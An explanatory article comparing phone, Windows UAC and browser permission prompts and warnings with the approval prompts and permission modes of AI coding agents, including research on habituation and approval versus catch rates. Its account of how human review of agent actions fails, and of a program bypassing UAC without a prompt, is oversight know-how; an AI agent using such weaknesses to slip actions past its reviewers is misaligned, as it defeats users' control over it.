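# Permission Prompts on Phones, Browsers and Desktops as Precedents for AI Agents

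## What a permission prompt is and how to tell whether it works

A permission prompt is a message that halts an action until the user allows or refuses it. A phone shows one when a map app first requests the user's location, a browser when a website requests camera access, and Windows when an installer tries to change system files. Older systems mostly did without prompts because a program could do whatever the person who started it could do. Newer platforms start each program with few powers and require it to request the rest. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons for involving users. Prompts tell them about risks and give them a part in decisions about their own security and privacy.

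AI agents now ask their users similar questions. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Each such action, for example a shell command or a file edit, is a tool call. Many agents can stop before a tool call and wait for a person to approve it. Well before agents existed, researchers studied whether people's answers to such prompts on desktops, browsers and phones protect anyone.

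### One request from start to finish

A messaging app on an Android phone might have a button for sharing the user's location. Android runs every app in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on what the app can reach, and the phone's location lies outside it. Google's *Request runtime permissions*, a guide for app developers, describes what happens when the user taps the button. The app checks whether it already has the location permission, meaning the authority to use that resource. If it does, it reads the location and no prompt appears. If it doesn't, it may first show its own screen explaining the request. It then sends the request to Android, which displays a prompt that the app cannot customize. Android passes the user's answer to the app, which either gets the location or has to work without it.

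On Android, how long an answer lasts depends on which one the user chooses. "Only this time" expires soon after the user leaves the app, and the next request brings the prompt back. If the user taps Deny twice for the same permission, Android stops showing that prompt for as long as the app stays installed. Recent versions also revoke an app's sensitive permissions if nobody opens it for a few months.

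Now a coding agent. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, works in a programmer's project folder, where it reads and edits files and runs commands in the shell, the computer's text interface. Suppose the programmer wants a bug fixed, and the model decides to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. The model only proposes this tool call. The program around the model compares it with any standing rules, which the user or an employer has set in advance to allow, refuse or ask about a class of actions. If no rule settles the matter, the program halts and displays the command, a short description ("Run the test suite") and up to four answers:

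- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for `npm test` commands
- yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts
- no

If the user says yes, the command runs. If the user says no without giving a reason, the agent stops and waits. If the user says no and gives a reason, the agent receives it and keeps working.

Answering "don't ask again" saves a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to later sessions in the same project. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, reading a file needs no approval, and a blanket approval of file edits lasts only until the session ends. Telling the model never to run a certain command will influence what it attempts, but the program enforces permissions, and only the rules and settings change what it allows.

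That sequence applies in Manual mode, one of Anthropic's permission modes. A permission mode is a setting that determines which tool calls the program runs, which it blocks and which need the user's approval. In current versions, most people's interactive sessions now start in auto mode instead, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated environment where the agent can't cause damage.

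### Prompts, warnings and sandboxes

A security warning is a message that something looks dangerous, which the user can heed or override. It can look just like a permission prompt, with a box, some text and two buttons, but it has a different trigger. A browser shows a phishing warning because software has found something suspicious about that particular site. Android shows the location prompt because an app wants the location, and the prompt is the same whether the app is honest or dishonest. So when people override an accurate warning, something has probably gone wrong, while people who allow a permission request are usually right to do so. Researchers don't always use the terms this way. Felt and colleagues use "install-time warnings" for the list of permissions that Android at the time showed for every app, harmless or not.

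A sandbox restricts a program without prompting the user. Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether an agent asks before an action, from sandboxes, which determine what the action can reach once it runs. Suppose the programmer approves `npm test`, and the test script turns out to contain a line that uploads private files. The prompt can no longer prevent the upload, but a sandbox that blocks network access still would. Prompts also depend on sandboxes, because denying an app access to the user's location has no effect if the app can read it anyway.

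Prompts differ in timing too. The system grants an install-time permission when the user installs the program. A program requests a runtime permission while it is running, usually when it first needs the resource. According to Google, Android users granted even sensitive permissions when they installed or updated an app until version 6.0, which moved those permissions to runtime. Android still uses install-time permissions for low-risk actions, which Google's *Permissions on Android* says "minimally affect the system or other apps."

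Runtime and install-time prompts both have drawbacks. A runtime prompt appears when the user can see what the permission is for, but it interrupts, and it is useless when nobody is there to answer. Felt and colleagues describe a security app that deletes the owner's text messages after a thief has taken the phone, which needs permission in advance. An agent that works overnight has the same problem. An allow rule (a standing rule that allows a class of actions) solves it much as an install-time permission does, by having the user decide early, when they know least about how the program will use the permission.

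### Scope and least privilege

The scope of a grant is which resource and which action it covers, for how long and for whom. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* already included this idea in its definition of a permission as "a particular form of allowed access," which makes permission to read a file separate from permission to write to it.

Android's location prompt lets the user set part of the permission's scope. According to Google's *Request location access at runtime*, the user picks precise or approximate location, and then "While using the app," "Only this time" or "Deny," which makes four possible grants and a refusal. An app that receives only approximate location can later request precise location, which brings up a new prompt. For Android 17, Clifford and Rulhania (2026), in *Redefining Location Privacy*, announced a redesigned prompt that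 makes the precise and approximate choices easier to tell apart, and a location button that developers can place inside an app. Tapping the button starts the request for precise location, and consent lasts for that session only.

The coding agent requests permission for one action, and a plain yes allows that action once, whereas a phone app that is granted a resource may use it many times. The second answer on the list extends the agent's permission to every `npm test` command, with any options after it, in every later session in that project.

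The usual rule for how much access to grant is the principle of least privilege. NIST's *least privilege* entry, from the US standards agency's security glossary, defines this as restricting users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. A weather app, for example, needs to know the user's town but not their street address. The principle limits the damage when a program turns out to be malicious or faulty. But if each grant covers less, the program has to ask more often, and each extra prompt uses up some of the user's limited attention. Most designs for permission prompts try to limit both access and interruptions, and all of these have drawbacks.

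### What the user has to do

A prompt protects someone only if they do several things in a row. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* lists in detail the points at which people fail in security tasks. For a permission prompt, the list reduces to four points.

The user has to notice the prompt and look at it long enough to take it in. A prompt that blocks the screen forces the user to notice it enough to click something, but the user may not read it. Habituation, the decline in response to a repeated stimulus, makes reading less likely, and experiments on repeated warnings have measured this effect.

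Then the user has to understand the message. "Allow this app to access your location?" is easy to understand. Most people would not understand a forty-character shell command with three abbreviations, and a programmer in a hurry may follow only half of it.

Even users who understand a prompt's wording need to know whether the action serves the task at that moment, and the prompt may not include that information. Android's location prompt names the permission but not the app's reason for wanting it, so Google tells developers to explain the reason separately. The command `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test," and the agent may have edited that file a minute earlier, so a user can understand the command without knowing what it will do. Cranor advises designers to consider, before asking people anything, whether they have knowledge or expertise that would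 let them decide better than the software could. Users often do when the request is to share their location, because only they know whether they want to share it, but they may know less than the agent does about the contents of a test script.

Last, the user has to act on the judgment. A person with doubts may still click yes because the prompt is blocking what they were trying to do. Users can also approve something by accident. In earlier versions of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file edit approved that kind of action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment. Anthropic has since changed what the shortcut does.

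A failure at any of the four steps is enough to let a harmful request through. If a user managed each step nine times in ten, and the steps were independent, all four would succeed only about 66% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide to how good a prompt has to be, because real steps aren't independent and Cranor warns against reading the framework as a strict sequence.

### Approval rate and catch rate

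Four terms are common in research on prompts and warnings. The approval rate is the share of permission prompts that users allow. The click-through rate is the share of security warnings that users override. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that a human or automated reviewer refuses. A false alarm is a prompt or warning about something harmless.

The approval rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, since it requires only a log of answers, but a high rate is weak evidence that nobody is paying attention. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses 9 of the harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. A careless reviewer who refuses 29 requests at random has the same approval rate, 97.1%.

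| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 10 | 9 | 0.29 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 990 | 20 | 28.71 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 2.9% |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careful one lets through one of the ten harmful requests and the careless one lets through nearly all of them. The careless reviewer has about a three in four chance of catching none.

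A line of algebra shows why. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

When *p* is small, as it is here at 1%, the catch rate has little effect on the total, which depends almost entirely on *f*, the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer turns down. In ordinary use nobody knows *p* either, so one observed number isn't enough to work out *p*, *f* and the catch rate.

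If we know how many requests were harmful, the approval rate can still give an upper limit on the share of them that a reviewer caught. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests. The reviewer has refused only 5, so they caught at most 50% of the harmful ones.

Comparing approval rates between two systems is even riskier, because the rate depends on which requests trigger a prompt. Suppose a designer identifies 900 of the harmless requests as obviously safe and lets them run without a prompt. The careful reviewer now sees 100 prompts and treats each kind of request as before, catching 9 of the 10 harmful ones and refusing about 2 of the 90 harmless ones. The approval rate drops from 97% to about 89%, even though the reviewer is just as careful. The number of false alarms also falls, from 990 to 90, and that may well affect how the reviewer behaves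 later. Cranor notes that people who have seen an indicator give false alarms may take it less seriously.

The catch rate isn't enough on its own either. A reviewer who refuses everything catches all 10 harmful requests but makes the program useless, so researchers should also report the share of harmless requests refused. The catch rate also counts every harmful request equally, whether the damage is a lost draft or a leaked password. Measuring it takes a lot of work because logs of real use seldom record which requests were harmful. A researcher must either plant harmful requests and watch what people do, or judge a sample of real ones by hand.

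## Windows User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC) is the Windows feature that asks for approval before a program makes system-wide changes. It first appeared in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. Microsoft later published figures on how the prompts affected software and its users.

Windows already had two main kinds of account. An administrator could change anything on the computer, while a standard user could run programs but couldn't make system-wide changes such as turning off the firewall. Companies commonly gave employees standard accounts and kept administrator accounts for a few IT staff. Home users mostly had no such division. *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on a Microsoft engineering blog by Ben Fathi, who ran development of the core of Windows, reported that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights, leaving aside company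 machines and those with Parental Controls. Fathi explained that Windows made the first account an administrator because every machine needs one and because people expect to be in charge of their own computer.

Because people commonly used administrator accounts, many software makers assumed their programs could change the system, whether or not the programs needed to. Those programs failed on standard accounts, which gave people another reason to remain administrators. Any program an administrator ran, including a virus, had full access to the machine.

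### Two tokens and a prompt

Vista still made the first user an administrator, but it no longer gave administrator rights to every program that user ran. When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two security tokens. A token is a record of rights that Windows attaches to a program and checks when the program tries to do something. Ordinary programs run with a token identical to a standard user's, while the other token carries full administrator rights.

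Suppose a user opens a photo editor's installer. Windows detects that the installation needs administrator rights and pauses it. The screen dims, and a prompt appears on the "secure desktop," a separate display that ordinary programs can't draw on or send clicks to. This makes it harder for malware to imitate the prompt or answer it for the user. If the user clicks yes, the installer runs with the administrator token.

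A standard user sees a similar prompt but has to supply an administrator's password, smart card PIN or fingerprint. On a family computer, this lets a parent decide what the children install. A company can instead set Windows to refuse the request and show a message that the employee can't change the system.

Approving a UAC prompt means trusting a program with the whole machine, whereas approving Android's location prompt grants access to one resource. A photo editor's installer may only need to copy some files into one folder, but the administrator token it receives would also let it turn off the firewall. To decide well, the user mostly needs to know who made the program and where the file came from.

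### The effect on software makers

In the first months after Vista's release, people saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions. (A session runs from logon to logoff, up to 24 hours.) With Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update, the share fell to 33%. The number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts fell 78%, from 775,312 to 168,149, by August 2008. Fathi credited developers for updating their software so it no longer requested rights it didn't need.

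A program that raised a prompt every time it started annoyed the customers who had paid for it. The developer could often fix this with a modest change, such as saving settings in the user's own folder instead of a system folder, which removed the prompt for every customer who installed the new version.

The figures probably overstate the effect. As Fathi noted, people install more software and change more settings when a machine is new, so prompts would have become rarer as machines aged even if developers had changed nothing. The count of different programs would have fallen for the same reason, since most installers run only once. That count also depends on how many machines sent in data, which Fathi doesn't give, and all of them belonged to people who had volunteered to share it. But Vista was still spreading to new machines during this period, which should have pushed the count up. Unless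 the sample shrank a lot, better software probably accounts for a large part of the drop.

Microsoft was slower than other companies to reduce the prompts its own programs caused. Windows accounted for about 40% of all prompts. Its components caused 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 of the top 50 in Service Pack 1, even though the service pack had removed some prompts from common tasks such as copying files. Some prompts also duplicated each other. For example, Internet Explorer showed a confirmation prompt before running a downloaded program, and the UAC prompt often followed immediately.

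### The effect on users

Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% in Service Pack 1. Fathi was concerned that they were answering out of habit.

Users may have approved User Account Control prompts carelessly, but the approval rate doesn't show whether they did. Most prompts appeared just after someone had opened an installer or a settings window, when approving was the right choice. One user complained to Microsoft about having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do." The refusals don't prove that users were careful either, since they may have refused only harmless requests. High approval rates for coding agents are just as hard to interpret.

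In one of Microsoft's laboratory studies of Vista's prompts, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing the dialog, and some didn't remember having seen one. Someone who can't say why a prompt appeared has little basis for a decision. When Microsoft later tested new designs, 83% of participants could explain them. Participants liked that the new versions were simple, highlighted verified publishers, gave the file's origin and asked "a meaningful question."

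That is a big improvement in understanding if the two tests were comparable, but Fathi doesn't give the number of participants in either. Neither test measured the catch rate, and a person who can explain a prompt may still approve a harmful program, particularly one they went looking for.

Outside researchers also found that people understood little about UAC. In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) used a user study and interviews to examine how 45 people dealt with accounts and prompts in Vista and Windows 7. They judged that 69% of the participants did not use UAC correctly. All 45 used an administrator account, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of a low-privilege account or the risks of a high-privilege one. Participants did know that standard accounts restrict what users can do.

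Microsoft had hoped that more people would run Windows with standard rights. *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post by DeVaan, another of its Windows executives, called this the most effective way to secure a system against malware and predicted that it would become more common as more software worked without administrator rights. The study's 45 participants, none of whom used a standard account, are too few to establish how common such accounts were by 2010. But if one in ten users had used one, there would be less than a 1% chance that a random sample of 45 included none of them. The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, so this calculation is only suggestive. Still, it seems that better software alone had not persuaded many people to switch.

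### Windows 7 and the quieter default

Vista in effect offered two settings, always notify and never notify, and the second was hard to find. Windows 7, released in 2009, had four settings. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* described them while Windows 7 was still in development.

| Setting | Prompt when a program tries to change the system | Prompt when the user changes Windows settings | Secure desktop |
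|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify (as in Vista) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify only about programs (new default) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify only about programs, without the secure desktop | Yes | No | No |
| Never notify | No | No | Not applicable |

The third setting was useful on machines whose video drivers made the switch to the secure desktop slow, but it provided somewhat less protection against software that tries to fake the user's answer.

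The new default removed many of the prompts that annoyed people most, those about changes they had just started themselves. DeVaan explained the choice with an experiment on a pre-beta version of Windows 7, in which half the participants had the "always notify" setting and half had the new default. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions under "always notify" and about 4% under the new default. The two groups had similar rates of malware infection.

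DeVaan also argued that fewer prompts could make each one more useful. Microsoft's data from several sources indicated that people got substantially less from the information in a prompt as the number of prompts grew, and the company wanted to keep users from answering yes by reflex. Controlled experiments with repeated warnings have since studied that reflex more directly.

The malware finding is weaker than it sounds. Microsoft counted only infections that its Defender software cleaned up, so the count left out any malware that Defender missed. DeVaan didn't give the size of the groups or the length of the trial, and infections may have been too few to reveal a difference. Both settings also kept the prompt before software installation, which DeVaan considered the most useful one. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that the extra prompts about Windows settings did little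 good, but it can't show whether prompts in general keep malware out.

### The objection during the beta

To skip prompts for the user's own changes, Windows had to tell them apart from changes made by a program. It did this partly by letting certain trusted Windows programs gain administrator rights without a prompt. Critics of the beta pointed out that other software could exploit these programs.

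The most embarrassing case was the UAC level, which was itself a Windows setting. The blogger Long Zheng had published a demonstration that sent keystrokes to the settings window and turned UAC off without a prompt. Most people who commented on DeVaan's post wanted only one exception, a prompt before any change to the UAC level, rather than a return to Vista's prompts. Since people rarely change the level, this exception would hardly ever have pushed anyone over two prompts in a session. Some commenters went further and said that if any program could get a trusted program to run code with administrator rights, the default setting was no longer much use.

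DeVaan replied that none of this was a vulnerability, because the malware would already have to be running on the machine. Browser prompts, email programs that block dangerous attachments, and a filter for malicious sites all made it harder for malware to get that far without the user's consent. DeVaan added that clever malware would avoid operations that need administrator rights anyway, and that the "always notify" setting didn't have the problem. One commenter defended Microsoft by arguing that a malicious installer the user approves already has full rights, so it doesn't need the trick.

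That argument works for installers, but not for a program that gets in some other way and starts with only the standard token. The two-token design was supposed to restrict exactly that kind of program, yet under the beta's default the program could have removed the restriction unnoticed. The critics had the stronger argument, and the fix they asked for had almost no downside. Within days DeVaan and Steven Sinofsky, who led Windows engineering, announced in a follow-up post that changing the UAC level would require confirmation.

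Microsoft kept automatic elevation for other trusted programs. It did not treat the UAC prompt as a security boundary, meaning a barrier that it commits to fixing whenever someone finds a way around it.

### Administrator protection in Windows 11

Windows 11 now has a stricter alternative to UAC for people with administrator accounts, described in Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026). At sign-in, the user receives only a token with reduced rights. When a program needs more, Windows asks the user to approve the request and prove their identity through Windows Hello, which accepts a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. Windows then uses a hidden account, separate from the user's own, to create an administrator token for that one program, and destroys the token when the program ends.

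The hidden account has its own profile, or set of personal files and settings. Under UAC, an administrator's ordinary and elevated programs share a profile, so malware with few rights could alter a file there and wait for an elevated program to read it. Separate profiles are meant to prevent this. Administrator protection also removes automatic elevation, so the user must approve every administrative operation. This brings back some of the interruptions that Microsoft removed in Windows 7.

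Windows Hello confirms that the right person is answering the prompt, and a program can't fake a fingerprint as easily as a click, but this doesn't make the decision itself any easier. A user who wrongly trusts an installer will approve it with a fingerprint too. The extra effort might make some people stop and think, or it might become routine.

Few people have the feature so far, so UAC remains the usual system in late 2026. Microsoft disclosed the feature in October 2025 and began a gradual rollout on August 27, 2026, according to its *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). It is off by default, and organizations can turn it on through their management tools. It supports the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, but not yet Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops. *Windows 11 version 26H2 now generally available*,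 Microsoft's late-September announcement of the annual update, as reposted on a Windows forum, lists it among the security improvements and notes that administrators still have to enable it.

Microsoft also now claims less for Administrator Protection. *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, a forum guide by Brink, still includes an older description of it as "a new security boundary." In the August release notes, Microsoft describes it as a way of hardening Windows and says it isn't formally a boundary.

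### Why software changed more than users did

UAC seems to have done more to change software than to improve users' decisions. Developers who wanted to eliminate a prompt had time, expertise and a clear goal, while users had a few seconds in the middle of another task and seldom learned whether they had answered correctly. After a user approves a hundred prompts and nothing bad happens, reading the next one carefully feels like a waste of time.

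UAC also put pressure on developers even when users didn't read the prompts. A customer who clicks yes without looking still finds the interruption annoying, and may complain or choose another product. So UAC could reduce the number of programs with excessive rights even if it was nearly useless for catching malware.

Vista pushed developers to write programs that didn't need administrator rights, both through the prompt and by no longer granting those rights automatically. A program that needed them had to request them or fail. Microsoft could have omitted the prompt and let such programs fail, which would have put more pressure on developers but broken a huge amount of existing software at once. The prompt kept old programs working while developers adapted. It also interrupted users, and some turned UAC off and lost its protection.

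Developers cannot eliminate every prompt. An installer that adds a program for every user of the machine needs administrator rights, so Windows shows a prompt however well the installer is written. Malware often requests permission at this same step, so the most important prompts still depend on the user's judgment.

The 2008 figures do not suggest that Vista users became more careful as prompts became rarer. The approval rate rose from 89% to 91%, though it should have fallen somewhat if harmless prompts were disappearing and users were staying equally careful. The change is small, and developers may have happened to remove the prompts that users had been refusing.

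Administrator protection could again put pressure on developers to update programs that rely on always having administrator rights. In replies to Brink's guide, forum users reported that software from AMD, Logitech and Intel was asking for administrator approval at login, and one concluded that the companies would have to fix it. But the feature is off by default, so far fewer customers will see such prompts than in Vista's day, and the companies have less reason to hurry. Two forum users who found the feature switched on without having asked for it went back to UAC.

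## Browser warnings about unsafe sites and bad certificates

Overriding a browser's security warning is more likely to be a mistake than approving a User Account Control prompt. How much more likely depends on how often the warnings are false alarms, which differs greatly between the two main kinds of browser warning.

### What the warnings mean

A malware or phishing warning means that the address, or something the page loads from elsewhere, is on a list of dangerous sites. Chrome and Firefox use Google's Safe Browsing list, which covers sites that infect visitors' computers or try to trick people. False alarms are so rare that *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) puts the ideal click-through rate close to 0%. Chrome still lets people override these warnings. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) explains that a determined user might otherwise turn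 Safe Browsing off for good, or open the site in a browser that doesn't block it.

A certificate warning concerns the connection to the site. With HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, the browser has to confirm that it has reached the right server and not an impostor somewhere on the network. The server sends a certificate, a file that names the site and carries the signature of an organization called a certificate authority. The browser checks that the name matches the address, that the certificate is within its dates, and that a chain of signatures connects it to an authority the device trusts. If any check fails, the browser stops loading the page and shows the warning. (Researchers often call these SSL warnings, after an older name for the encryption.)

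An attacker who impersonates a bank on a café's Wi-Fi would normally fail the browser's certificate checks, but so would the bank itself if someone there forgot to renew the certificate. The browser usually can't tell the two cases apart, and the innocent one is far more common. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) estimated that users saw hundreds of millions of certificate warnings a month when nobody was attacking them.

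The click-through rate for certificate warnings is hard to interpret because a person who overrides one is usually right that there is no attack. Designers disagree about what people should do when a warning is a false alarm. Some want them to turn back anyway, because losing visitors gives a site a reason to fix its certificate, much as irritated customers gave Windows developers a reason to fix their software. Others want the warning to include enough information for people to recognize a false alarm and continue.

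### Laboratory studies

In 2009, most of the evidence suggested that people ignored certificate warnings. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) surveyed 409 people about the warnings in three browsers. Fewer than half said they would continue to the site, but most could not accurately explain a warning in their own words. Some thought the warnings were about viruses. One respondent wrote, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen," which might be a reasonable view of malware, but using a Mac doesn't stop someone from intercepting the connection.

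The researchers then had 100 people look up information online in a laboratory, where certificate warnings appeared on their bank's website and on a university library's. The share who overrode the warning was much higher than the survey answers had suggested:

| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

Participants were nearly as willing to override the warning on their bank's website, where an attack could cost them money, as on a library's. Firefox 3's warning stopped more people than the others did, but it was so complicated to override that some participants asked to use a different browser. Some who appeared to heed it may have been unable to get past it.

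Being in a laboratory can also make people less careful. When Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov repeated the experiment, 80% of Firefox users overrode the warning on their bank's website, but over 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In a 2007 study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of the 57 participants overrode a bank's certificate warning, but only 36% of those who used their own passwords instead of playing a role did so.

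### Twenty-five million real warnings

To avoid these problems, Akhawe and Felt measured what people did in ordinary browsing. In the spring and early summer of 2013 they collected counts from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data, covering 25,405,944 warnings. The click-through rates were mostly low:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
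| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings in five of the six categories, which is evidence against the idea that nobody pays attention to them. The malware and phishing results are the most convincing, because nearly all of those warnings were accurate and the samples were large. Some of the difference between the browsers comes from what triggers a warning. If a respectable site loaded an advertisement from a dangerous address, Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning, whereas Firefox silently blocked only the advertisement. Chrome users therefore saw more warnings about sites they trusted.

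Firefox's certificate figure is less certain. It comes from 10,976 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome. It also leaves out warnings in a small frame within a page, which users might not have noticed. With those included, the rate was only 4.3%.

In Chrome, 47% of users who overrode a certificate warning did so in less than 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. Users were also fastest to override the most common error, a certificate from an untrusted issuer. They overrode it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates. This could be a sign of habituation, which later experiments studied with eye tracking and brain scans. But some users were clearly making choices. In Firefox's confirmation box, users unticked the option to remember the override 21.3% of the time. Few looked for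 more information, and users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

### Why the two browsers differed

Chrome users overrode certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users did, a gap of 37 percentage points. Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations, and Google later tested some of them.

Chrome's certificate warning took one click to override and Firefox's took three. But Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks and Firefox's took one, and Chrome users still overrode those more often. People seem to make one decision and then click as many times as they need to. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) supports this with an experiment in which 98% of the people who took the first step past a two-step warning also took the second. A more demanding step had more effect,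 since about 15% of Firefox users turned back at the third step, a separate box with technical details.

In the same experiment, randomly chosen Chrome users saw a copy of Firefox's warning. They clicked through 56.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for Chrome's own warning. The copy lacked Firefox's third step, which Felt and colleagues estimated would have lowered the rate by up to 8 more points, so the design accounted for 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The copy worked just as well without Firefox's picture of a policeman, and adding pictures of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's own warning barely changed its click-through rate. Firefox's version therefore probably worked better because of its wording, layout or default button.

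Even when Chrome used Firefox's design for certificate warnings, Chrome users overrode far more of them than Firefox users did. Akhawe and Felt thought differences between the two browsers' users could explain only a few percentage points of the gap. Less cautious users would also have overridden more malware and phishing warnings, and the gap for those warnings was much smaller.

The browsers also differed in which warnings people could override. Chrome did not allow overrides on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. People could not override 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. The study counted only warnings that people could override. If Chrome users would always have turned back at those important sites, this difference alone could explain up to 15 points of the gap between the browsers.

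Finally, Firefox by default remembered an override permanently, while Chrome showed the warning again. Suppose someone turns back at one site with a bad certificate but visits another nine times. In Firefox, they see two warnings and override one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same visits produce ten warnings and nine overrides, a rate of 90%. As with approval rates, a difference in click-through rates may reflect only a difference in which decisions the two systems prompt users to make.

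These explanations overlap, so their contributions can't be summed. But together they leave little reason to think that Firefox users were twice as careful.

### Skilled users and familiar sites

Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users overrode 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux offers no extra protection against a fake login page, though its users might reasonably worry less about malware, most of which targets other systems. People who ran Chrome's daily test version overrode 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version.

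The pattern had exceptions. Linux users overrode fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did, and users of Firefox's daily test version overrode malware warnings about as often as other users. Akhawe and Felt also assumed that people who use Linux or test versions are more skilled, but didn't measure skill. Still, the results suggest that expertise alone doesn't make people heed warnings. Skilled users may trust their own judgment more, or be curious about what the browser has blocked.

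Familiarity with a site had a clearer effect. Almuhimedi and colleagues analyzed 3,875,758 malware warnings in Chrome over 28 days in early 2014. People overrode 25.4% of warnings about sites in their browsing history and 13.1% of warnings about new ones. The daily rate was fairly steady for new sites but ranged from 15.6% to 54.3% for familiar ones. The researchers couldn't fully explain these swings, but news coverage may have contributed. In February 2013, two incidents involving advertising networks led to malware warnings on popular sites. In the first, the company called the warning a false alarm, and users overrode 15% of that day's warnings. In the second, five days later, news stories urged people to heed the warnings, and users overrode 8%.

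The researchers also asked nearly 1,400 people what they would do about a malware warning in imagined situations. In the basic version of the survey, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to an unknown blog. Many thought the warning had to be a mistake because a site as well known as YouTube couldn't contain malware.

Criminals break into respectable sites and use them to spread malware, so a site's clean record is weak evidence that it is safe today, even though relying on past experience is sensible in most of life. The warning mentioned this in its third sentence, but participants either hadn't read that far or weren't convinced. Participants who opened pages with more detail about the threat were just as likely to continue to the site as those who didn't. Almuhimedi and colleagues recommended a separate warning for familiar sites, explaining that the site is usually safe but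 temporarily compromised.

### New words and a new design

Google next tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. Chrome's old text explained that the operating system did not trust whoever had issued the site's certificate. The new version began, "Your connection is not private," and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit card numbers. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) compared the new text with that of four existing warnings, using 7,537 answers to short online surveys.

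People were asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might let malware onto the computer or let a hacker read the email, which was the correct answer. With Chrome's old text, 37.7% answered correctly, compared with 49.2% with the new text and the 50% expected from random guessing. Most people also overestimated what an attacker could reach, and the new text didn't help with that. They were better at judging the risk of a real attack, and with either text they rated it higher on a banking site than on a movie site.

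The new design had much more effect. It showed a bright blue button for leaving the site, and a plain gray link labeled "Advanced" that people had to click before they could find the way to continue. Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, meaning that the appearance of the page promotes the safe choice even to someone who doesn't read it. To separate the effects of words and design, they randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to four versions of the warning:

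| Text | Design | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 67.9% |
| New | New, gray background | 41.7% |
| New | New, yellow background | 46.7% |

The new wording alone lowered the click-through rate by 1.2 percentage points, and the new design with the gray background lowered it by another 26. When Google released that version to everyone in August 2014, the rate fell from 63% to 38%. It was 39% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the drop.

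The experiment is strong evidence that design affects what people do, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. Chrome didn't record which warnings were about real attacks. Since most were false alarms, most of the extra people who turned back were probably avoiding harmless sites. Google accepted this because a mistake during a real attack could be serious, and could even send a dissident to prison. Some users may have missed the link to proceed and thought they had no choice. The researchers found no complaints about this in Chrome's help center, but people who quietly switched browsers would not have appeared there.

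A designer can steer people toward one answer only when that answer is usually safer. One answer is usually safer for a malware warning, and arguably for a certificate warning. This is much less clear for a permission prompt, where refusing may break the feature the user just asked for.

After the redesign, Malkin and Egelman (2018) surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about why they heeded or overrode real warnings. Their paper, *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, still listed comprehension as a challenge.

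### Fewer false alarms

Browsers can also show fewer unnecessary warnings. If someone regularly visits a harmless site with an expired certificate, a warning on every visit teaches them that warnings are pointless. But if the browser remembers the choice to proceed forever, one mistake during an attack leaves the user exposed indefinitely.

In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should remember a user's decision to override a certificate warning. They randomly assigned users to one of six policies and analyzed 1,614,542 warnings. Besides the click-through rate, they measured a "regret rate," based on how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when they next saw it.

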